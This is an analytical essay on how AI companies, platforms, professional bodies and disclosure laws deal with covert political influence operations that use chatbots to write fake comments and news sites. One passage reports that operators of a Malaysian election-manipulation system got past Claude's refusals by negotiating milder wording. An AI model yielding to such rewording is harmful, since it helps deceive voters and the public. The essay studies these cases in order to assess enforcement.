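AI companies and social media platforms, like newspapers, can shut out a publicist whether or not the publicist belongs to a professional body. They can also act quickly. In May 2024 STOIC, an Israeli firm that manages political campaigns, began using ChatGPT to write fake comments about Indian politics. OpenAI disrupted some of this activity less than 24 hours after it started, according to its report *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024).

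### What the AI companies forbid

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bans fake endorsements, testimonials, voter letters and comments, along with "other astroturfed activity". OpenAI also forbids producing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Messages tailored to particular voters break this rule "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". Campaigns may still use ChatGPT to plan events, summarise research or help with a speech that a person will deliver.

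This rule is stricter than a ban on astroturfing needs to be, because a candidate who openly signs every AI-written email also breaks it. OpenAI says it wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt. The guidance is vaguer about corporate campaigns, which usually target legislators and regulators, because it bans lobbying without explaining what counts as lobbying. The ban presumably covers a platform that drafts 20,000 letters for a client, but not a resident who asks ChatGPT to polish a letter to the council.

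Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in September 2025, forbids creating political movements that misrepresent their source, scale or nature. This covers movements that hide their sponsor as well as those that invent supporters.

### The commercial operators they have caught

Both companies publish reports on some of the operations they have shut down, and several of the operators were marketing or public relations firms. One of these firms, STOIC, used ChatGPT to invent people of a given age, gender and location. Michigan Public (2024) reported that STOIC's accounts posed as Jewish students, African Americans and concerned citizens, and posted about the war in Gaza. The work was careless, as some accounts shared the same profile picture and sometimes two of these replied to the same post.

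Comm&Sense is a public relations and marketing company in Makati, Philippines, according to The Inquirer's *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov’t drive*, so it is the kind of firm that professional bodies write their codes for. OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) links it to accounts that used ChatGPT to choose themes for replies to political posts and then to write comments in bulk, mostly of ten words or fewer. The comments typically praised President Marcos or attacked his vice-president. The accounts also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for the service. Comm&Sense had not replied to The Inquirer's questions by the time of publication.

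Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Anthropic's model Claude to fill fake local news sites aimed at six continents. The agency rewrote some stories with opposite political slants for different audiences. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, a sign that one operator controlled them.

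BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold access to a system for manipulating Malaysian elections. The system used census and voter data to profile all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and customers could set the number of artificial views for each target. One request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. Claude refused parts of the work, including a fabricated dossier that it identified as political defamation, but the operators negotiated milder wording and carried on.

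Anthropic also banned a Kenyan marketer who requested political tweets in batches of 50, asked that they look spontaneous and used the same method to promote shops. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) covers an apparent Russian marketing company. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers a private Chinese contractor that probably worked for provincial governments.

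Both companies usually rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A Category 1 operation stays on one platform, and a Category 2 operation uses several. In both categories, there is little or no sign that real people spread the content.

| Operator | Disclosed | How the AI company found it | Scale | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOIC, Israel | May 2024 | Not stated, but outside researchers had already described the network | Fake accounts on several platforms, four websites posing as activist groups | Category 2 |
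| Comm&Sense, Philippines | June 2025 | Not stated | Thousands of comments, five TikTok channels | Category 2; no comment found with more than single-digit reactions |
| "Stop News", Russia | October 2024 and October 2025 | Not stated | Fake news outlets for Africa and Britain, videos with an AI newsreader | Category 2; about 255,000 YouTube views, no sign of wider sharing |
| Unnamed contractor, China | June 2026 | Not stated | Comments and images from supposed Americans | Little engagement |
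| LKM Company, France | September 2026 | Investigation of influence operations in the region | 8,913 articles on about 70 sites, over 300 X accounts | Category 2 |
| BBS Bilisim, Turkey | September 2026 | Anthropic's own detection systems | About 1,000 fake X accounts, a fake news site | Category 2 |
| Unnamed marketer, Kenya | September 2026 | Tip from OpenAI | Batches of 50 tweets | Category 1 |

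Outside researchers report much the same as the AI companies, which have some reason to play down the harm their products do. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* finds that some AI-enabled operations rely mainly on mass-produced, low-quality posts and get little engagement. Publishing the details also lets outsiders correct the ratings. OpenAI first put Stop News in Category 3 because British websites seemed to have formed partnerships with it. VIGINUM, a French government agency, and other researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional, and OpenAI lowered the rating. All these figures describe only operations that somebody caught, and more careful ones may still be running.

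Clients may not know how few people see their campaigns. The BBS dashboard recorded millions of views for one official's account, a figure that Anthropic couldn't verify. A sponsor who believes such numbers will overestimate *G*, the gain from deception, and may keep paying.

### Two operations that found an audience

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two operations, one run from Russia and one from Iran, that had been much more successful. The Russian one controlled a Social Research Center in Latin America, apparently through an invented woman called Mia Clark. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre employed local researchers who seem not to have known whom they worked for. The operators also made fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of their false claims spread far enough to prompt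 official denials. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level.

The Iranian operation used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles with about a dozen publications. One of the publications had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators' own social media comments attracted little attention.

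The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. Much of the centre's published material was original research by its staff. Banning the accounts therefore took away some office help but left the staff, the contacts and the website. An AI company has most power over operations that depend on it for content, and so far those have reached few people. (A front organisation doesn't guarantee an audience either. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank that reached relatively few people.)

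### What platforms can remove

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bans what it calls "coordinated inauthentic behaviour". Its 2018 definition covers groups that "work together to mislead others about who they are or what they're doing", even if their posts are true and their accounts belong to humans. On its face, the definition applies to hired agencies as well as foreign governments.

*Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that Meta has narrowed its focus to "adversarial threat actors". A domestic company that organises real supporters under their own names would probably escape Meta's attention.

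Meta went further than OpenAI against STOIC by banning the firm itself and sending it a cease and desist letter. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* that it had "disrupted the activity, not the company". A ban on a firm should also cover its work for future clients. But STOIC had already replaced accounts that platforms disabled earlier that year, so even a ban on the whole firm depends on recognising it when it returns.

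Platforms were still removing some fake accounts in 2026. X appears to have suspended accounts in one of the Chinese networks without help from OpenAI. These removals don't show how many networks the platforms miss. The European Union's Digital Services Act is meant to let researchers check, and a portal for requesting non-public data opened in October 2025. According to Kunst and colleagues, platforms delay or refuse even requests for public data. The rules also don't clearly entitle researchers to the records they most need, such as when accounts posted and how they are connected.

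### Compared with the professional bodies

AI companies see the kind of planning papers that no professional body could have demanded from APCO, because agencies now paste them into chatbots. The Chinese contractor had ChatGPT edit a report on how to avoid detection by Facebook. Iranian propagandists used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide from Anthropic, but repeatedly named their institutions in conversation with Claude. Looking for deceptive plans also reduces the privacy of honest campaigns, because the company has to monitor their confidential plans too.

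The companies have also been more open than the Public Relations Society of America, which kept its cases secret. They publicly named STOIC, Comm&Sense, LKM and BBS. They help each other too. OpenAI found a Chinese operation in 2025 through a lead from Meta (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an operator OpenAI had banned the year before was using Anthropic's model. OpenAI could make the link because Anthropic had published the details.

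That example also shows how weak the penalty is. For a determined operator, *F* is little more than what it takes to open another account. Comm&Sense seems to have tried several times to get back into ChatGPT. Stop News returned within a year and used other companies' tools to make its videos. A person in rural Bangladesh who produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

An AI company also doesn't usually learn who is paying for a campaign, so when it bans an agency, the sponsor can hire another. Anthropic traced LKM's sites to the agency but couldn't confirm who its customers were, and it couldn't identify the organisation behind the Kenyan tweets.

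AI companies have the same conflict of interest as the trade bodies, since they write their own rules and decide which cases to publish. OpenAI's June 2026 report concerned Chinese accounts that criticised American data centres and, in one connected network, OpenAI itself. OpenAI gave detailed evidence of deception and acknowledged that public worries about electricity prices were real. But hardly anyone had seen the posts, and the report also promoted OpenAI's view that data centres are a foundation of "democratic AI". Readers cannot know whether the company would be as quick to expose a covert campaign in its favour.

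Lost revenue has probably not been much of an obstacle to enforcement so far, because a small agency's account is worth little to OpenAI or Anthropic. A large advocacy platform that paid for millions of letters would be harder to turn away, but none of the firms in the table was a customer of that kind.

Some operators, such as the Chinese company GoLaxy, answer to no British or American professional body, and an AI company could cut them off only if they were customers. Leaked GoLaxy documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System". According to Kunst and colleagues, it collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles of political targets and generates content in bulk. Researchers at Vanderbilt University and Doublethink Lab reviewed the documents, which cover campaigns against Hong Kong's protest movement in 2020 and around Taiwan's 2024 election.

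An operator with an open-weight model doesn't need to be an AI company's customer, and Olejnik's experiments found that small open-weight models can keep up a fake persona. OpenAI reports that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises running Chinese open-weight models on local machines. Yet the operators OpenAI caught in June 2026 had used ChatGPT, for reasons the company couldn't determine. Companies can still ban operators who choose a convenient tool over one that is safer for them, though each ban gives those operators a reason to switch.

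### Real people, machine-written messages

Kunst and colleagues use the term "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which software writes the messages and real people post them. An organiser sends an instruction through an app. A language model turns it into thousands of messages, each in the style of the person who will post it, and that person approves it with a tap or two. The software then tracks which messages do well and adjusts the next instruction. One product, LogiVote, writes comments for people to post from their own accounts and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

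Such tools can be reasonably defended because they help people who hold an opinion but struggle to put it into words, and they let scattered activists compete with paid advertising. Under a dictatorship, people are also safer posting in their thousands than alone. The objection is that participants merely approve what someone else wants said, while readers think they are seeing independent agreement. Kunst and colleagues suggest that the main wrong may be hiding the organiser, more than using a machine to help with the writing.

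They would accept the favourable view if four conditions held:

- Poor groups can use the tools on much the same terms as rich ones.
- Participants can see who is behind an instruction, who funds it and what it is for.
- They can make substantial changes to the text.
- The operator is identifiable and discloses as much as other political spenders do.

They conclude that the commercial products fail all four. This is too sweeping for their evidence, some of which is the vendors' own marketing. The GoLaxy documents, as they describe them, also show profiling and mass production of content, but not volunteers who post it. But their argument for regulation doesn't depend on proof that the campaigns persuade anyone. They argue that AI removes the repetition that used to expose coordinated campaigns.

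AI companies can sometimes detect that a real speaker has a hidden sponsor. Anthropic banned an account that it linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The account had been used to ghostwrite testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, and the instructions required that neither speech mention the UAE. Anthropic found the plan in the account's files but couldn't confirm whether anyone delivered the speeches.

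### What the disclosure laws cover

The resident from the first section is a good test case. She used the AI tool of "Neighbours for Open Streets", the scooter company's secret front group. Suppose she posts the message under her own name.

California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, doesn't cover a person who reads an AI-generated message and chooses to post it. The law applies only to accounts whose posts are all, or nearly all, not the result of a person, and it is limited to sales and elections.

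Article 50 of the EU's AI Act imposes two relevant duties, both originally due to apply from August 2026. AI providers must put machine-readable marks on generated content, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of existing systems until February 2027 to comply. Whoever publishes AI-written text on matters of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it, unless the text has undergone human editorial review. Kunst and colleagues think light checking by a campaign's editors could be enough to qualify for this exemption. Even without the exemption, the label wouldn't name the scooter company.

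The EU's regulation on political advertising, most of which has applied since October 2025, comes closest because it requires political advertisements to identify who is behind them. It covers attempts to influence legislation as well as elections. If the company paid the resident to post the message, it would probably count as political advertising. If she posted it unpaid because she agreed with it, it would look more like a personal opinion, which the regulation does not cover. A private letter to a councillor would be even harder to classify as an advertisement.

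At the United Nations in September 2026, Britain's prime minister announced a National Centre for Information Defence. It was still only a proposal on 27 October, when CIPR wrote to offer publicists' expertise. CIPR describes the centre's purpose as resilience against disinformation and hostile information operations, which doesn't obviously cover a sincere resident and a local scooter company.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The protection depends on who supplied the content, although Kunst and colleagues count Section 230 among the laws built on a distinction between humans and bots. A platform that carries a resident's post is protected, but a site that wrote the post for her would have more trouble claiming that the words were somebody else's. Even so, laws on hidden sponsors may not apply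 to that site.

Kunst and colleagues propose making the operators of such tools register like American political action committees and disclose their funding. An operator would have to register if it met three conditions:

1. It writes, substantially drafts or selects the content that users post.
2. A central directive determines the timing and targets.
3. A political actor pays it to help spread the content.

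This puts the duty on the organiser rather than the resident, which avoids much of the anonymity objection that opponents raised to lobbying registers. But the third condition comes from election law. Unless "political actor" includes a company that wants a parking rule dropped, "Neighbours for Open Streets" wouldn't have to register. A broader test could apply whenever somebody pays to have the public contacted on a political question.

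### Checking who is speaking

Some proposals would check whether a person wrote a comment unaided, rather than who sponsored it, by having websites monitor typing patterns or block pasted text. Kunst and colleagues object that this would penalise people who use AI because they are writing in a second language or have difficulty with writing. A campaign could also get round these checks by asking supporters to retype the text.

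Checking identity is more useful for public comments, because an agency mainly needs to know that the sender exists and agreed to send the message. A check of official identity documents would have stopped most of the fake net neutrality comments in 2017. It would not help in the case of the resident and the scooter company, because she would pass the check.

The harm from requiring identity documents depends on how many genuine commenters the requirement deters. If it had deterred one in five in 2017, when about 4 million of the 22 million comments were genuine, the agency would have lost 800,000 genuine comments and blocked nearly 18 million fakes. At the same rate, an agency with 10,000 genuine comments and 500 fakes would lose 2,000 genuine comments to block the 500 fakes. The people deterred would disproportionately include those without the right documents and those who fear an employer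 or the immigration authorities.

Collecting identity documents also creates a risk of theft. Hacked records supplied many of the names on the fake comments of 2017, and an agency that stored copies of passports would create another target for hackers. The agency could reduce that risk by having an outside service confirm each identity and keeping only the result. It could also demand documents only if a sample check of commenters found many fakes.
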